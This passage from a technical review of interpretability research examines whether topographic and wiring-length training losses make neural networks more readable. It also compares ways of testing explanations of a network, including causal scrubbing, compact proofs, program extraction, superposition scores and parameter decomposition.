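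Nainani names superposition as the biggest threat to the study's conclusions. Modular training might make a network so sparse that its remaining units are all polysemantic, and then a small circuit would not directly lead to an interpretable module. The study measured the circuits' size and outputs but not the selectivity of their units, so its results cannot rule this out.

### Losses that make neighbours alike

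Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, measured both circuits and single units in a much larger network. Their training loss also gives units positions, but it comes from work on reproducing the maps in the brain's visual cortex, where nearby cells tend to respond to similar things and some regions respond mainly to faces or to scenes. Several groups have tried to do this with losses that reward neighbouring units for being alike.

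Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, do this through the weights. They arrange a layer's units on a sheet, so the weights from any one input form a picture on it. They blur the picture by shrinking it to a third of its width and height and enlarging it again, and their loss falls as the picture becomes more similar to its blurred copy. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, instead use activity in a language model:

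$$\text{spatial loss} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \text{corr}(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{d})\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ lists how strongly the activities of each pair of units correlate, and $\mathbf{d}$ lists one divided by the distance between them. The loss is low when nearby units respond alike and distant units don't. Rathi and colleagues describe it as an easily computed proxy for wiring length, but it does not restrict the connections, so a unit can take input from anywhere without an added penalty.

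Ranka and colleagues present their loss as the one from *TopoNets*, although the formula is different:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

The sum covers pairs of adjacent units on a grid, $w_i$ holds the weights of unit $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The length of a connection does not appear. The difference from a wiring-length penalty is easiest to see with two neighbouring units that share two inputs, when all the connections have length 1:

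| Weights of the two units | Wiring-length penalty | Neighbour loss (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0 |

The wiring-length penalty is the same in all three cases. The neighbour loss penalises only the arrangement in which each unit carries its own input, and it is the same for two identical mixed units as for two identical pure ones. It is therefore a reason to expect groups of similar units, but not units with a single meaning.

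It could even make superposition worse. Deb and colleagues found that the smoother a network's maps were, the fewer independent directions its activity varied in. In Ranka and colleagues' networks, the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance likewise fell from 167 to 142 with the strongest loss. If a network represents the same number of features in fewer dimensions, the features' directions have to overlap more.

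### Circuits and units in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Ranka and colleagues trained one with 12 layers to sort photographs into 100 classes. They applied the loss to one weight matrix in each layer, with the units on a 16-by-24 grid, and trained three networks at each of three strengths. Average accuracy was 61.2% without the loss, 61.4% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 59.6% at $\alpha = 1$.

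For each of 20 classes, the researchers picked the 16 units most active for that class. They copied these units' activity from an image of the class into an image of another class and measured how much the outputs changed. They divided this change by the change from copying 16 random units. To measure selectivity, they scored each unit from 0 (equal response to all 100 classes) to 1 (response to only one class).

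| Strength α | Effect relative to random units | Average distance between the 16 units | Average selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 |

The effect of the 16 units grew with the strength of the loss, while selectivity barely changed. A unit that responds equally to $k$ of the 100 classes has a selectivity score of $1 - \ln k / \ln 100$, so an average of 0.234 corresponds to units that each respond equally to 34 classes. With the strongest loss, the average still corresponds to 34 classes. The share of units that scored above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, or from about one in 384 to three in 384.

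Ranka and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activity. With the strongest loss, the average number of features active at once fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134, and the share of features that were almost never active rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. They present this as suggestive evidence of less superposition, but warn that it may partly reflect lower accuracy. Across their nine networks, accuracy accounts for 72% of the variation in the number of active features.

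The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile with the described method, which keeps only an autoencoder's 32 strongest features active. A second autoencoder, with 1,536 features, had between 1,189 and 1,316 active on average, more than three quarters of the total. The features were much less selective than the units they were supposed to explain, with average selectivity scores between 0.021 and 0.026, equivalent to responding equally to about 90 of the 100 classes. These autoencoders probably did not find the network's real features, so they are poor evidence about superposition.

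### A missed gain or a misleading ratio

Ranka and colleagues conclude that the loss organizes units into better circuits, and that single-neuron measures don't capture this gain because they are computed one unit at a time. This is possible in principle, since separable functions can share units. Saha and colleagues found this in recurrent networks and report a similar result for ordinary vision models, in which an image's content and artistic style occupied separate subspaces across overlapping units. To check this, they used test images that each had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style, and looked at which of these were closest in each subspace.

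The selectivity score is crude as well. A unit that detects fur would respond to dozens of animal classes, so it could score as badly as a unit that responds to 34 unrelated ones. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that their classes may be too coarse to identify such meaningful units.

The evidence fits at least as well with the opposite reading, that the circuits did not become any easier to understand. Even without the loss, the most active units had 1.68 times the effect of random ones, probably because they have more activity to copy. The loss can account only for the rise from 1.68 to 2.79.

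Spatial clustering doesn't explain much of that rise either. Ranka and colleagues chose the units in each group by activity, not position, although they call the groups "topographic clusters". At $\alpha = 1$, the average distance between units in a group was 9.95, compared with 10.62 for random units and 2.14 for a compact four-by-four block, so the groups were spread across most of the grid. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the units were not significantly closer together than in the ordinary networks, yet more than half of the rise in their effect had already occurred.

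Duplication could raise the ratio without any better division of labour. If 16 units each shift an output by 1 in the same direction, the total shift is 16. If each shifts it up or down at random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically about 4. A loss that makes units more alike could therefore increase the combined effect of units that respond to the same class. Deb and colleagues found signs of such duplication in a language model. They removed 19% of its parameters by shrinking its sheets of units, while largely maintaining its performance.

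The patching test also measured how much the outputs changed, not whether the network then recognised the class. Ranka and colleagues did not check whether changing the 16 units for one class affected other classes, though Saha and colleagues made the equivalent check for tasks. If most of those units respond to many classes, changing them would probably affect those classes too.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the test behind the reported $p < 0.0001$ treats 60 combinations of class and network as independent when they come from only three networks at each strength. A test on the three network averages gave $p = 0.082$. In a smaller transformer with four layers, the ratio never rose above 1.42, and it was lower at $\alpha = 1$ than at $\alpha = 0.1$. Ranka and colleagues trained only one such network at each strength, so they can't say why.

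A fairer test of the claim would be to choose compact blocks of units by position and compare their effects on each class with those of scattered units of similar activity. If a block affected one class much more than the scattered units did, and had little effect on other classes, the neighbour loss would have created a class-specific group of units that a reader could find on the map.

### Maps of meaning in language models

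*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) builds locality into the network itself by changing the attention operation in two ways. In ordinary attention, each position in a text has a list of numbers called a query, which the network compares number by number with a list called a key at every other position. In a Topoformer, the numbers in both lists lie on a grid, and the network compares each number in a key with the sum of a small neighbourhood of the query. The layer that processes the result is also restricted to local connections, whereas a wiring-length penalty would only discourage long ones.

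Researchers trained a 16-layer version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, with spatial constraints. It scored 75.3 on a standard set of language tasks, compared with 76.9 for a similar model without the constraints. They then gave it pairs of sentence types, such as sentences about living and non-living things, and coloured each unit by which type it responded to more strongly, which produced maps with clear regions.

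The regions on the map look more distinct than the activity behind them. Average activity across the units was nearly the same for both types of sentence, and the map showed small deviations from this shared pattern. Its colours represented statistical significance, which can be high for a tiny but consistent difference. A simple classifier could tell the sentence types apart about as well from the ordinary model's activity as from the spatially constrained model's, so the constraints had mainly made existing information easier to see.

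Binhuraib and colleagues write that "the interpretability problem is far from solved" and give polysemantic units as one reason. Their maps helped them see which units preferred which sentences, but they found the main patterns in the maps hard to interpret.

*TopoLM* has a similar limitation. Rathi and colleagues found groups of units that preferred verbs or nouns, like those seen in brain scans. The clustering was moderate at the level of single units and became strong when they averaged neighbouring units to imitate a scanner. Averaging is reasonable for a comparison with brain data, but it hides differences between neighbours that matter to someone who wants to know what each unit does. The spatial loss also made the model slightly worse at predicting the next word, raising its error from 2.966 to 3.075.

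### No test on a large language model

No published work appears to have tested a wiring-length penalty on a large language model. Liu and colleagues trained only a tiny transformer with BIMT. They suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning with BIMT might make large language models more interpretable, and the journal version of their paper still lists large models as a future direction.

Related methods have been applied to language models, but none of them penalizes connection length. The language models in *TopoNets* had about 125 million parameters, and *TopoLM* was similar in size to the smallest GPT-2, but both methods penalize differences between neighbouring units. The cluster penalty that Golechha and colleagues applied to small language models counts connections between blocks, regardless of the distance between them. Weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most weights kept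 at exactly zero, do not assign positions to units.

*Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs* (Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest related models, which are versions of Meta's LLaMA language models with up to a billion parameters. The training method can start with a sparse network in which nearby units are more likely to be connected. During training, it removes weak connections and adds new ones based on the pattern of existing connections, without a penalty on length. The largest model, with 30% of its possible connections, did better than a fully connected one. The goal was efficiency, so the paper compares the models' performance but not how easy they are to understand.

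A sensible first test of a wiring-length penalty on a small language model would use BIMT without swaps. Nainani found that swapping increased memory use during training by almost half and made training much slower, and BIMT was as easy to prune without it on the formula task. Comparing the result with the same model trained with L1 alone would show whether penalizing distance adds anything beyond sparsity.

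## How to measure whether a computation can be read

To test legibility directly, researchers have to score how well a particular short explanation of a network predicts its behaviour, or try to produce such an explanation automatically. Circuit size and unit selectivity do not measure how well an explanation predicts behaviour.

### Swapping values that should be equivalent

An explanation of a network implies that certain changes inside it will not affect its output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a unit that supposedly detects even numbers. If the unit does only that, replacing its activity on 4 with its activity on 10 should not change the output.

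Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies this idea to a whole explanation at once. The researcher supplies a dataset, a graph of the steps in the explanation, and a map from each step to a part of the network. The algorithm works backwards from the output. If a part is supposed to represent some quantity, the algorithm replaces the part's activity with its activity on a random other input that has the same value of that quantity. If a part isn't supposed to matter, the replacement can come from any random input. The score is the percentage of performance that remains, where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels.

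For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial explanations kept 88% and 84% of performance, and a more detailed one kept 72%. Redwood Research studied how attention heads in a small language model continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time. The standard explanation kept only 35% of performance, and several amendments raised this to 86%. One of the researchers has since written that such results led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later.

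Sparse wiring doesn't guarantee a good score. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, which proved a much harder test to pass than one that replaces unused parts with their average activity.

A wrong explanation can also pass. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a network is meant to add up a list whose last number is −1 or 1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The wrong explanation is that the network ignores the last number. Swapping that number makes the error 0 on a quarter of runs, 4 on another quarter and 2 on the rest. The average error is still 2, so the explanation keeps 100% of performance. Checking inputs one at a time would show that the explanation is wrong.

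In superposition, features share units, and the interference between them can hurt a network. Scrubbing's random swaps can break up the correlations that cause this interference. Redwood Research warns that an explanation that ignores those correlations can then look more accurate than it is. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two ways of computing the same quantity unless the explanation spells out the intermediate steps.

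The result of an intervention can also depend on how it is done. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of silencing the same attention heads. The measured effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites evidence that a swap can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carries the feature. Repeating the swap on a random group of the same number of units is a useful control.

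### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of how a network works into proofs about its accuracy. A checking program based on the explanation takes the network's weights and computes an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The method also measures how much computation the program needs.

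They trained small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied what they attended to. Anyone can find the exact accuracy by trying all 16.8 million inputs, which takes no understanding at all. The explanation makes shorter proofs possible:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
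|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Analyse the network's three internal paths separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The middle proof needs about four million times less computation than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points, because the explanation leaves out details that affect the worst case. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs that simplified the attention calculation in the same way, and found higher guarantees for networks that the simplification fitted better.

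A proof can give a low guarantee even when the network is well understood. The 400 faint weights in an earlier example could add up to 20 times their typical total, and a proof that doesn't examine their signs has to allow for that. Gross and colleagues found that such worst cases compound. When they simplified several matrices separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. For a BIMT network, it would make sense to set the invisible weights to exactly zero first, check that the network still works, and write the proof for that version.

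Researchers have since applied the method to harder tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists Wu and colleagues' strict test of their account of permutations as an application of compact proofs.

### Extracting a program

Software can sometimes write the explanation. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a method that turns a trained recurrent network into a Python program. Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark, who developed BIMT, also helped develop MIPS.

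MIPS looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then rotates and rescales its hidden state into a standard form. Next, it checks whether the hidden states fall into discrete clusters. For example, if a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the changes from one state to the next. In binary addition, MIPS found four clusters, which represented the output digit and the carry, and recovered the method taught in school.

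MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Its failure on a task is weak evidence that the network is unreadable, because the method assumes discrete states. It failed on tasks where networks stored continuous quantities, and on others where noise put a few wrong entries in an otherwise clear table.

A correct program can still be hard to read. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without its clean-up steps produced a correct program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With those steps, it produced a program that simply stored five numbers and added them. The score therefore has to include program length.

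The variables in these programs can be directions in the hidden state, so a network whose units all mix several quantities can still yield a short program. Michaud and colleagues found that networks usually stored integers in such mixed directions. A small L1 penalty sometimes helped extraction by aligning the directions with individual units, which suggests that BIMT could also help.

### Counting features per unit

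Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer holds without requiring anyone to name them. They train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activity and calculate $p_i$, the share of the autoencoder's total activity that belongs to feature $i$. The effective number of features $F$ and the superposition score $\psi$ are

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

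where $N$ is the number of units. Ten equally active features give $F = 10$. On five units, $\psi$ is 2, and any score above 1 indicates superposition. In toy networks where the right answer was known, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

The choice of $N$ matters for wiring-penalized networks because many of their units are idle. If 20 effective features share 10 active units in a layer of 100, including the idle units in $N$ hides the crowding by lowering $\psi$ from 2 to 0.2.

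The autoencoder's mistakes also affect the score. For example, it can fail to recover features, as Cui and colleagues described. Features can also share units without superposition, so a unit can have more than one meaning even when the score is low.

### Splitting the weights instead of the units

All these methods leave open which parts of a network an explanation should be about. Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts in the weights themselves. Suppose inputs $a$ and $b$ feed two units, which compute $a+b$ and $a-b$. A diagram shows four equally thick lines, and neither unit has a single meaning. But the weights split neatly:

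$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

One piece carries $a$ to both units and the other carries $b$.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach, but its method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a more scalable method. The latest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), was the first to decompose a full language model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters.

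Each piece reads one direction of activity and writes to one direction. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, fully or partly, must not change the output. If two pieces cancel each other, both count as needed, because deleting only one would change the output. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

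The method produced about 10,000 pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to opening brackets. Pieces in the attention layers typically extended across several heads, although heads are the obvious blocks to draw in a diagram. Allowing the method more pieces barely changed how many it used.

The decomposition is still rough. With only the needed pieces running, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Removals found by 20 steps of adversarial search changed the model's predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83 (0 means no change), but after 320 steps the divergence was 40.2.

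A tidy diagram can be misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces that make the model close an angle bracket. A graph of 14 pieces predicted the bracket correctly when all the others were switched off, but failed completely when the adversary could switch others back on. For a closely related prediction, the graph that survived adversarial pruning had 162 pieces.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. For CSS code, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. They also used the resulting pieces to predict the effect of an intervention. In a 12-layer model, they found pieces that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". When they exchanged the directions that two pairs of pieces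 write to, the model swapped the completions, with little effect on other text. The training had not optimized for this, so the result is strong evidence for those pieces, though short memorised phrases are an easy case.

Decompositions can vary between runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the best-matching pieces from two full decompositions of the same model had average similarities of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Decomposition may also miss redundant mechanisms, because a few of them can be enough to reproduce the output.

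### A protocol for three tidy modules

Suppose a network monitors a machine and outputs a count. Its inputs are independent and consist of pressure, temperature and vibration readings and 12 fault flags. Each reading has 100 equally likely values, half of which call for a warning, and each flag is on 1% of the time. The diagram of the last hidden layer shows three separate modules with three active units each, but information from every input can reach every module. A reader proposes that each module detects one kind of warning and that the network adds the three results.

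The reader could be right, in which case the modules do separate jobs and the flags have no effect. Alternatively, the functions could be superposed, with each module also representing four of the flags, so that it holds five features on three units. Later layers then read out each flag and add 1 to the count for it. Or the count could be spread out, with the flags ignored and each module carrying a third of the total. The reader should write down the expected results for all three cases before running any tests:

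| Test | Separate jobs | Superposed functions | One function spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance kept under causal scrubbing | 100% | 86% | 67% |
| Change in output after giving the pressure module its activity from an input that differs only in having a pressure warning | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Accuracy guaranteed by a module-by-module proof | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Extracted program | Adds 3 yes-or-no variables | Adds 15 yes-or-no variables | Adds 3 equal shares of one count |
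| Superposition score $\psi$ | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Plain number of features per active unit | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.11 |
| Pieces found by parameter decomposition | Each within one module, 3 functions in all | Each within one module, 15 functions in all | Each spanning all three modules |

These results assume a network that makes no errors and methods that find every feature. The scrubbing scores are surprisingly high for wrong explanations. When the count is spread out, each swapped module still has the right value for one kind of warning and random values for the other two. The mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for shuffled labels, so scrubbing preserves 67% of performance. A reader who didn't know this might take 67% as a sign that the explanation is mostly right.

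With superposed functions, the explanation misses 12 of the 15 features and still keeps 86%, because the flags are rarely on. The failures are easy to find in individual results. At least one flag is on for 11% of inputs, and the scrubbed count is wrong for about 90% of those.

The proof is much stricter. If the reader's explanation is right, the proof requires checking only 300 sensor readings instead of 4.1 billion possible inputs, provided that the faint weights can't add up to half a warning. The two wrong explanations put no useful limit on what else each module might contribute, so the worst case for both is a wrong count on every input. The proof therefore rejects both but doesn't distinguish between them.

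The score $\psi$ does not detect the superposition. It stays below 1 even with 15 features on nine units, because each flag accounts for only 0.6% of the total activity. The plain count detects it if the autoencoder finds such rare features. Similarly, if program extraction treats the rare clusters as noise, it returns the reader's three-variable program, which is wrong on 11% of inputs.

The spread-out network is legible even though it fails the reader's tests. An equally short explanation, that every module carries a third of the count, could pass all of them. A failed test is therefore evidence against the explanation being tested, and only repeated failures with good alternative explanations begin to suggest that the network itself is illegible.

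### Tests on wiring-penalized networks

Researchers have run simpler versions of these tests on BIMT networks. Liu and colleagues deleted visible weights, silenced whole modules and wrote out formulas by hand, a manual form of program extraction. Nainani used activation patching to find circuits. The methods in this section come from work on other networks. Causal scrubbing was applied to a parentheses checker and a small language model, compact proofs to the largest-of-four transformers, MIPS to recurrent networks without a distance penalty, and parameter decomposition to toy and language models. Bereska and colleagues counted features in toy models, image classifiers and a small language model.

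BIMT's modular addition network would be a good one to try causal scrubbing on first. In the discussion below Redwood Research's post, one researcher reports that explanations of modular addition in ordinary networks held up quite well under it. The swaps could also help show whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. In a Clock network, a module's contribution to the scores depends only on the sum of the two numbers. Both 3 + 10 and 21 + 51 equal 13 modulo 59, so swapping a module's contribution between them should change nothing. In a Pizza network, the same swap would cut a frequency-1 module's signal for 3 + 10 from 93% of full strength to less than 3%.
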